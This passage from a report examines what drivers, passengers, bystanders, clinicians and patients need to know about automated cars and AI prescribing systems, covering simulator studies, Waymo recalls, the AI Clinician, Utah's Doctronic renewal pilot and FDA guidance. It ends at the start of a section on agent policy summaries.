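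Even this result is uncertain, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had reacted in time. A successful takeover may have raised the rating, rather than higher awareness making the takeover successful. Each combination of display and lighting had only six drivers. All had practised on a silent failure beforehand, which probably made them more alert than someone driving home from work. The simulator also paused as soon as a driver took over, so the experiment could not show whether the driver would then have steered safely. The paper's discussion reports higher awareness at night, but its results show lower awareness.

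Koo's experiment and this one both suggest that a driver benefits more from information about the road than from information about the car's next move. She can also check the boxes against what she sees. If a cyclist has no box around him, she learns that the car may not have detected him. A car that describes its reasoning in fluent sentences allows this check only if the sentences accurately reflect what the software detected.

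### Passengers with no controls

A passenger cannot use a warning to avoid a crash, so studies of passengers mostly measure trust, comfort and whether people like the information. These outcomes matter to companies that want customers and to passengers who would otherwise be frightened during the ride, but they don't show that the information makes anyone safer.

One early question was when the car should explain its actions. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, had 32 people ride in a simulated automated car under four conditions: the car gave no explanation, explained before it acted, explained afterwards, or explained and then let the person approve or reject the action. People trusted the car more, and preferred it, when it explained beforehand. Their anxiety and mental workload did not differ between conditions.

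However, a car that explains everything in advance would talk a lot. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a voice that announced every event immediately with a more selective one. The 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, wore virtual-reality headsets and sat in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. At different times they watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched videos on the phone. The selective voice announced an approaching emergency vehicle immediately. It waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and it said nothing about a mild slowdown, a work zone or a pedestrian crossing ahead.

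| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Announces everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| The communication was appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| It interrupted me | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| I trusted the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |
| It was useful | 4.51 | 3.71 |

The lower usefulness came from the events on which the car stayed silent. When it only delayed a message, usefulness did not change significantly and people felt less interrupted. Participants also differed in ways the average trust score does not show. Those who already trusted automated cars tended to judge the selective voice more favourably, while those who did not tended to prefer constant announcements. One participant said that hearing about the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too", and was least comfortable when the car said nothing.

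That participant had a point, because silence is harder to interpret when a car announces only some of the pedestrians it detects. Suppose a car passes 100 pedestrians and fails to detect one of them. If it announces every pedestrian it detects, silence near a pedestrian always means that it has missed her. If it stays silent about 60 of the 99 it detects, only one silence in 61 means a missed pedestrian, and people will rightly learn to ignore silence. A passenger mostly loses some reassurance, but a Level 2 driver could lose the only clue that the car has missed something, so designers should not reuse a voice system that works well in a taxi in a car that someone has to supervise. Hamid and colleagues did not test this, since their simulated car responded correctly to every event.

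Simulators also leave out the physical experience of riding in traffic. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, report eight German studies with 144 participants. About three-quarters of them rode in an automated car or shuttle in real traffic, with the safety operator that German law required. The others watched videos, rode bicycles or took a shuttle around a campus.

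In the first study, which bears most directly on explanation, thirty-six people took an eight-minute shuttle ride, half of them with a screen that showed the vehicle's driving data. Passengers with the screen found the shuttle easier to use, enjoyed the ride more and felt more in control, although the screen gave them no control. The groups did not differ significantly on any other scale, including trust, perceived safety and transparency. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the screen improved understanding of the vehicle's actions, but the lack of a significant difference in transparency makes that doubtful.

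A later study in the series compared two screens with 14 passengers. The researchers expected people to prefer the one with a map and a sign that the vehicle was driving itself. Passengers instead gave higher ratings to a screen that showed only the speed and the output of the vehicle's laser sensors, including for how understandable the interaction was. The group with the map may have had more technical faults, so the result is weak evidence about which screen is better.

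The last study suggests when passengers might want an explanation. Thirty-two people wore a belt that measured their breathing and used an app to record how they felt. Their breathing rates tended to peak in the same places, mostly at junctions, and ratings in the app clustered shortly afterwards. Away from the junctions, six people had one of their ten highest breathing rates at a point where the car changed lanes unusually close to the kerb. A car could prepare explanations for such places in advance. But breathing is an imperfect guide to where passengers need them. In an earlier study in the series, which did not record voices, some of the shared peaks had no obvious cause and may have come from passengers talking to the operator.

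Blind and low-vision passengers have the most to gain from driverless taxis, but they cannot look out of the window to find out why the car stopped. Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, showed 35 people, 12 of them visually impaired, three videos of the same ride. The first had only safety-related sounds, the second added speech about the car's manoeuvres and the route, and the third also described sights and the surroundings at the destination. Average trust was 3.10 out of 5 for the first video, 3.97 for the second and 3.94 for the third. Visually impaired participants found the third version less practical than the second, but their views varied a lot. One blind participant wanted much more information, such as the car's speed and how much of the journey remained.

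Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, took 16 blind and low-vision people around Australian roads in a van whose human driver kept silent to imitate an automated car. Many said they were used to trusting drivers they couldn't see, and one said the car "might as well be driverless". Several wanted an explanation after a sudden event, and one imagined asking the car "what just happened?" after hard braking. They did not want constant commentary. One participant thought that announcing a bicycle he couldn't see was almost like mocking him.

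Some of the information blind passengers asked for would help them to act. They wanted to know how to find the door handle, whether the doors were locked, exactly where the car had stopped, and whether a pole would block the door as they got out. They also wanted a say if the car changed its route. These needs are quite different from those of drivers, because a blind passenger may be in most danger after the car has stopped.

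None of these passenger studies tested whether people could predict what the car would do next, although researchers have run such tests with simulated drivers. On current evidence, a moderate amount of well-timed information can make a ride more pleasant and sometimes raises trust. Nobody has shown that it helps passengers judge when a driverless taxi is safe to take.

### People outside the car

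Children crossing a road get no explanation from a self-driving car, so they rely on it to follow the same conventions as other traffic. In the United States, drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began to investigate whether Waymo's cars followed this rule. A media report of one incident prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

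In its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that in certain circumstances a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus would drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. This fault is particularly bad for people outside the car because they will reasonably take a stopped car as a sign that it has recognised the bus and will wait, whereas a car that never slowed down would have warned them. According to a complaint quoted by GovTech, a Waymo drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

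The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The board is looking into several of these cases in Austin, Texas. Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by November 2025. But on 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked, Coglianese reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, and it has declined requests to restrict its service near schools at busy times, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*.

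Two days after the query opened, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Two incidents led to the order. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and on Interstate 280 a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were carrying out a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that there was no collision. The order covers Waymo's commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026), and it will stay in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

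Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls covering its entire fleet, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles after restricting freeway driving earlier in the year.

An explanation could have done little about most of this:

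| What the car did | Who needed to anticipate it | Could telling people have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Drove on before the school bus had finished | Children and bus drivers | Partly. A bus driver who knew could have held children back, but nobody can brief every child. |
| Entered closed freeway lanes | Road crews and passengers | Hardly. A passenger could have avoided freeways, but a crew has little time to move. |
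| Failed to stay stopped for police signals | Police officers | Partly. An officer who knew could have stood clear and called the company. |

In all three cases, only an engineering fix or a limit on where the cars drive could have prevented the behaviour. Warnings could have helped some people stay out of the way, but they would have shifted the work of avoiding an accident from Waymo to bus drivers and police officers.

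Warnings can also go out of date. A school that told its bus drivers in December 2025 that Waymo had fixed the problem would have been repeating what the company said, and might have made the drivers less careful. A useful warning has to describe how the current software behaves in tests, not what the developer meant an update to do.

In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer says that the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. This figure is relevant to whether a city should allow the cars at all, but it is an average, so a bus driver can't learn from it what the cars do around school buses.

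Waymo's cars can ask remote workers for help with confusing situations, and these workers are the only users whose understanding might have prevented a violation. Wilson reports that in at least one case, a worker in Michigan misidentified a school bus and the car broke the law as a result. Remote workers need to know what the car will do with their answer and how serious a mistake would be. In the school-bus cases, their role is closer than the passenger's to that of the supervising driver in Wang's simulator.

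California gives police and firefighters some control over self-driving cars rather than an explanation of their behaviour. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and, if ordered, direct their cars out of an area or keep them away within two minutes. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* explains that police can cite the company for a traffic violation even when there is no driver in the car. These powers would help an officer clear cars from the scene of a fire, but would be too slow for an officer who has just raised a hand to stop a car.

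### What the rules require users to know

The EU AI Act leaves a carmaker's duties to inform users mostly to vehicle law. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes some duties of this kind. It creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who sits where she could control the car but does not have to drive while an authorised system is driving. She is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives during that time.

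The car can end this arrangement by issuing a *transition demand* for the user-in-charge to take control. The Act requires that she be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, and deal safely with the situation if she does not respond. Once the time runs out, she can become responsible for the driving again. She therefore most needs to know what the demand looks, sounds or feels like. She doesn't need to know why the car made it, although Koo's results suggest that a short reason would help her to drive well afterwards.

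The Act also restricts marketing. The government can reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and a business commits an offence if it promotes a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself safely without their attention. A driver who is misled before her first journey into believing that her Level 2 car is self-driving has no reason to watch for silent failures, and a better display will not help her if she is looking at her phone. The government says it intends to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

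UN Regulation No. 157 has set rules for automated lane-keeping systems since January 2021. After a car asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand"), it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The UN's forum on vehicle regulations planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which would also cover vehicles without a driver.

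Ten seconds is much longer than the 1.1 seconds that drivers had to spare in Wang's experiment, but a car can make a transition demand only if it detects that the driver needs to take over. If an authorised car fails without making one, the UK Act holds the company behind the system responsible, and the user-in-charge does not have to catch the mistake. The driver of a Level 2 car has no such protection, so she still needs to know where the car is likely to fail before she sets off.

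## What do clinicians and patients need to know about an AI that recommends or renews drugs?

A prescribing system can advise a clinician or act by itself. When it recommends a dose, the clinician decides whether the dose suits her patient, so she needs information that helps her recognise a bad recommendation. When it sends a prescription straight to the pharmacy, there may be nobody to check it before the patient takes the drug. The patient then needs to know what information the system has about her, because she may be the only person who can supply what is missing.

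A product can also start as an adviser and become autonomous later. In Utah, a company's AI renews prescriptions under a plan that reduces physician review in stages. Physicians first approve every renewal, then check renewals only after the AI has issued them, and finally check only a sample.

### The AI Clinician, an adviser for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse and organs can fail. Doctors in intensive care raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much of either can cause harm, and doctors disagree about the right balance between them.

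In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained an agent to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The agent learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at an American teaching hospital and did not treat anyone.

The agent has the same parts as the dosing agent. The researchers cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. A program then grouped similar blocks into 750 clusters, which served as the states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions. The reward came only at the end and depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days later, so the Q-values had to link that result to doses given days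 or weeks earlier.

The researchers then compared the agent's choices with what doctors had done in 79,073 other admissions at many American hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to what the agent would have recommended. On average, the agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given.

That comparison doesn't prove that the agent's doses were better. Doctors may give unusual doses to patients who are already dying, and those patients would do worse whatever the agent recommended. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues wrote with several of the AI Clinician's creators, advises readers to ask whether an agent had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. A doctor may have held back fluid because of how the patient looked or breathed, which the 48 variables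 might not capture.

The guidelines also warn that a large set of records can contain very few patients who received the treatment an agent recommends. For example, 72 hours of treatment make 18 four-hour blocks. If doctors chose the action the agent recommends in 70% of blocks, independently each time, only 0.7¹⁸ of patients, or about 0.16%, would have received the agent's treatment throughout. That is about 28 of the original 17,083. Statistical methods can also give some weight to partial matches, but the estimate may still depend heavily on a few patients.

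A doctor at the bedside has even less information for judging a recommendation. Suppose she wants to give a litre of fluid and the agent recommends almost none, because it placed her patient in one of 750 clusters and little fluid had the highest estimated Q-value in that cluster. She can't tell from this whether the other patients in the cluster resembled hers in the ways that matter, or how many of them received so little fluid. She also can't find out afterwards whether the agent was right, because she sees the outcome of only one of the two doses.

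In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to develop a rule for a single decision, when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving noradrenaline. They developed the rule on 3,608 patients and tested it on the records of 10,217 others from 227 hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of noradrenaline (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37). Patients whose treatment matched the rule had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for other differences between patients.

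This study was also observational, so it has some of the same weaknesses, but doctors can discuss its result much more easily. They can ask whether it makes sense to give the drug earlier and to nearly three times as many patients. They could not have learned from an explanation of a single recommendation that the rule differs so much from normal practice.

### What doctors did with the advice

In several experiments, researchers have shown AI recommendations to clinicians and recorded what the clinicians prescribed. In *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) gave 220 clinicians written descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose an antidepressant. Some descriptions came with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it agreed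 with a panel of experts.

The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. Wrong recommendations made their choices worse when the explanation was easy to understand but contained little information, a danger Ghassemi and colleagues warned of.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of an AI's explanation separately from the effect of its advice. In *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations With Explanations on Prescription Decision Making*, 86 intensive care doctors each saw 16 cases and chose doses of two drugs. Depending on the case, they had no help or saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered most.

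The AI's suggestions significantly changed the doses that doctors chose, but suggestions with explanations had no greater effect than suggestions alone. Doctors who called the explanations useful were also no more likely to have been influenced by them. A hospital choosing between two systems would therefore learn little about how either system affects prescriptions by asking its doctors which explanations they liked.

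In *Safety of Human-AI Cooperative Decision-Making Within Intensive Care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors can catch a dangerous dose recommended by an AI. They used a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Doctors prescribed two drugs for sepsis, then saw an AI recommendation that was either safe or deliberately unsafe, and could change their prescription. They rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

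The effect of these rates depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 5 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would reject 4 or 5 of those and about 28 of the 95 safe ones, so most of the advice they rejected would be safe. Rejecting safe advice does no harm if the doctor's own dose is just as good, but it removes much of the benefit of an AI that is better than the doctor.

The doctors also wore eye-tracking glasses. They made 37% more fixations on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanation or look back more at the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. They apparently recognised a dangerous dose from their own knowledge of sepsis, in which case the explanation contributed little.

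The doctors in the simulated ward may have done better than the clinicians choosing antidepressants because their AI's errors were easier to spot. An intensive care specialist can recognise a wildly wrong vasopressor dose, but several antidepressants may look equally reasonable for the same patient, so a clinician has less reason to doubt a poor recommendation. If so, explanations would be most valuable when the wrong answer looks plausible, but Jacobs's experiment suggests that simple explanations can do harm in those cases.

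With the help of clinical experts, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of hazardous dosing decision in *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*. On old records, the AI Clinician made fewer of these decisions than doctors had in three of the four categories, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward function to penalise such decisions, which made the agent safer without lowering its estimated performance. A doctor could also learn a list of hazards like this before her shift, so that she would know what to look for.

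### What clinicians asked for

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians use an AI's recommendations on real sepsis cases. Some ignored the recommendations and some trusted them, but clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another. For example, a doctor might start the vasopressor but wait an hour to see whether the patient needs the fluid. Explanations generally made the clinicians more confident in the AI.

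A doctor who negotiates in this way needs to know how the parts of a recommendation depend on each other, which a list of the most influential measurements would not show. The AI may have recommended little fluid only because it also recommended a high dose of vasopressor. If she accepts the fluid recommendation but rejects the vasopressor dose, she gives a combination that the AI might have ranked near the bottom of its 25 actions.

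For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine. The clinicians wanted to know which facts a model had used, how certain its prediction was for a particular patient, and when it was likely to perform badly. They also saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues worked with clinicians on the design of an antidepressant tool. The clinicians had little time in each appointment, and the tool had to accommodate their patients' preferences. The paper concludes that the tool should offer explanations on demand, particularly when its advice differs from standard care. A doctor about to prescribe the usual drug doesn't need to know why the AI agrees, but if it recommends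 something else, she needs to know whether it is using information about the patient that she overlooked or lacks information that she has.

In most of these experiments, the explanations showed which patient data had influenced the recommendation. A doctor could learn from them that blood pressure mattered most, which she would have assumed anyway, but not how the AI had performed on similar patients or what it predicted would happen if she chose her own dose instead.

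### The Utah pilot

In January 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI renew prescriptions as part of an official programme. The state's "regulatory sandbox" lets officials suspend some of their own rules so that a company can test new technology. The company is Doctronic, which also offers a free medical chatbot and video appointments with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) lists the programme's aims as closing gaps in access and reducing the delays that cause patients to run out of medicine.

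The service costs $4 and covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, describes each step of a renewal. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the photograph, then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.

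Next, the AI asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about her other medicines and whether she has had the blood tests her treatment requires. It then applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician if it is complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for these decisions but does not say what they are.

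Human review is supposed to shrink in three phases. In the first, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each one afterwards, and in the third, physicians review 5–10% of renewals every month. The agreement sets the first phase at 250 patients and the second at 1,000. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) describes a stricter version, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the AI had not yet reached 250 in all nine classes.

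The third phase could miss rare errors. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 of them are dangerous. If physicians review a random 5%, they have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 10. With a 10% sample, the chance is still about 35%. Over several months they would probably notice the problem, but by then other patients would have taken drugs from dangerous renewals.

### What the results show

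The state released results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. It escalated the other 28% to a physician, who thought the escalation appropriate in 69% of cases and overcautious in the rest. Per 100 requests, this comes to:

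| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information first | 6 |
| Escalated the case | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalated the case | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

The six requests in the second row matter most for autonomy, because an AI working alone would have renewed these prescriptions although a physician wanted something more, such as a laboratory result. Those renewals would not necessarily have harmed patients. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that none of the disagreements so far had carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for its medical board add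 that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the physician would both have approved the renewal, and the case would have counted as agreement. The 91% therefore measures how well the AI judges the information it has, but not how often that information is incomplete.

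Less favorable figures came out later, on 22 October 2026, when the public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say*. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If the AI completed all 13, they would make up more than 2% of its completed renewals. The company, however, has said that its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time and that no patient has had an adverse event.

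The AI thus completed at most about a quarter of requests, although it recommended renewal in 72% of the cases in the earlier figures. Both figures could be correct, because a request can fail before the AI makes a recommendation, for instance if it can't read the label or match the patient's name, and patients can ask for a human physician at any point. But a patient who reads the 72% figure might reasonably expect to get her prescription from the AI, and most people who made a request didn't get theirs that way.

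The number of renewals also affects when physicians can stop approving each one. Reaching 250 renewals in each of the nine classes would take 2,250 in total. If only completed renewals count, no more than two classes could have reached 250 by the end of September. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July, though the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

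Evidence from outside the company is only beginning to arrive. Nonalgorithmic reports that ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the results for the state. According to the state's page, an outside team also tried to make the AI misbehave and found possible weaknesses. Officials judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely, but they had no robust evidence of benefit by then because they had planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

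### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor uses it to adjust doses, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing a prescription without these checks may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

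The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and promised to involve the board more. This answered the objection to the pilot as it stood in April, but the board also worried about what would happen once physicians no longer approved each renewal. On that point, the state relied on its right to change or cancel the pilot if results were poor.

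The American College of Physicians (2026) also supported the board, writing to it in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Perrone reported that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor, although the state's later slides list several clinicians in a new advisory group.

### What the AI cannot see

The board's argument depends on what a doctor would notice that the AI would miss. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) defends the pilot but describes these gaps in unusual detail. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full health record would also show her kidney function, blood pressure over time, new diagnoses, past reactions to drugs, and whether a hospital has recently told her to stop taking a drug.

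Suppose the invented dosing agent had to work from such a database. The database would show that a patient takes a medium dose for high blood pressure, but not that her kidneys have weakened since her last appointment. The agent would use the wrong column of its table and give her the wrong dose, even though its policy was correct. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, 2026), which Nonalgorithmic quotes, says that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Doctronic's AI can ask her about recent changes, but she may not know that her kidneys are weaker until someone tests them.

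The state replied that doctors and pharmacists often don't see this information either. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records, and a busy clinic may approve refills without closely checking recent tests. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking her medicine, which has its own dangers. These are good reasons not to compare the AI with an ideal doctor. But the memorandum also concedes that past test results matter most in long-term treatment, which is the pilot's whole purpose.

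Officials considered requiring access to patients' health records but decided against it, arguing that it would add little safety because the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. They recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if a patient refuses both.

That argument is hard to reconcile with the list. According to the memorandum, the list excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, which Nonalgorithmic notes need blood tests to be used safely. It also includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum uses as an example of why kidney tests matter. The memorandum calls for current laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and it recommends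 removing flecainide, one of the two drugs that killed heart patients in the trial from the 1980s. An earlier review by clinical experts had left flecainide on the list. The state's slides confirm that one drug has since been removed.

### What patients, pharmacists and doctors are told

The agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients four things before they can use the service: the company's name and contact details, that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. Doctronic must also tell them that they can ask for a human physician at any point.

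The required disclosures are useful, but few of them help her decide whether to ask for the physician. They do not cover which records the AI can see, how often physicians disagree with it about drugs like hers, or whether a physician will check her renewal before she takes the drug. If she knew that the AI could not see her test results, she could mention an abnormal one or choose the video appointment. Like a passenger in a driverless taxi, she has no controls, but she has far more influence over the outcome than the passenger does because the AI relies on her answers.

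Pharmacists learn that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians. They may also know the patient. But they can't tell which renewals to question just from knowing that they came from an AI.

The company's proposal includes no step for telling the original prescriber about the AI's decision, though that doctor may have been counting on the next refill request as a reminder to see the patient. The AI logs every step of its decision so that reviewers can check it. But the agreement exempts the AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record of the encounter and let the patient see it, so the patient may have trouble finding out why the AI renewed or refused the prescription.

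The patient may also have trouble getting compensation. In May, state officials found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. They asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the limit. The state's slides list changes to the terms among the pilot's improvements, but at the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and denied any physician–patient relationship. The pilot agreement preserves the patient's legal remedies, and the company carries malpractice insurance.

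### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually provide care without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names four companies taking part.

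A first prescription requires more from an AI than a renewal does. When Doctronic's AI renews a drug, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the treatment, and the patient has already taken it. An AI that prescribes an acne treatment has to decide whether the patient has acne and which drug suits her. She has not taken the drug before, so she needs to know beforehand which side effects should make her stop taking it and call a doctor. Acne is rarely dangerous, but some acne drugs can harm an unborn child, so the AI must also find out whether she is or might become pregnant.

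### The FDA's test for independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals from the body, must work with ordinary medical information, and must make its recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

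The FDA explains this test in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers state what the software is for and which patients it suits, and describe in plain language how it works, what data it uses and how well it did in testing. The software should also show when relevant patient information is missing. In an emergency, a clinician may not have time to review any of this, so software for time-critical decisions generally still counts as a device. An advisory system like the AI Clinician would probably fail the test for that reason alone. A product that fails can still be legal, but the FDA's rules for devices apply to it.

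The FDA's list is close to what Tonekaboni's clinicians asked for, and it would give them more information than a ranking of influential measurements. But the FDA's test requires only that clinicians be able to review the basis of a recommendation, so a developer could meet it with a clear and complete page of information that few doctors open. In the simulated ward, doctors who saw an unsafe dose didn't look back at the patient's chart any more than usual, even though it was in the room.

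An AI that renews prescriptions by itself cannot meet the test, because no professional reviews the recommendation before it takes effect. Failing the test doesn't determine what the FDA will do about Utah. The state could suspend only its own rules, and its agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Patients in Utah should not take this as approval or as a sign that the FDA has found the system safe.

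## How can a short summary show what an agent does?

A policy summary shows a user what the agent does in a small selection of situations. The selection has to be small because nobody can review an agent in every state. A person who looked at one state per second would need about three trillion years to get through the 10²⁰ states in the earlier example.

Most of what an agent does is uneventful, so simply watching it isn't a good enough way to understand its behaviour. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that spends an hour stuck in traffic. A viewer may give up or stop paying attention before the few seconds that matter. Amir and Amir wanted a summary more like the videos that sports scouts use to judge players, but one that shows the agent's failures as well as its successes.

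### The three parts of a summary system

Amir and colleagues divide a summary system into three parts: a method for choosing states, a way of representing them that people can understand, and an interface.

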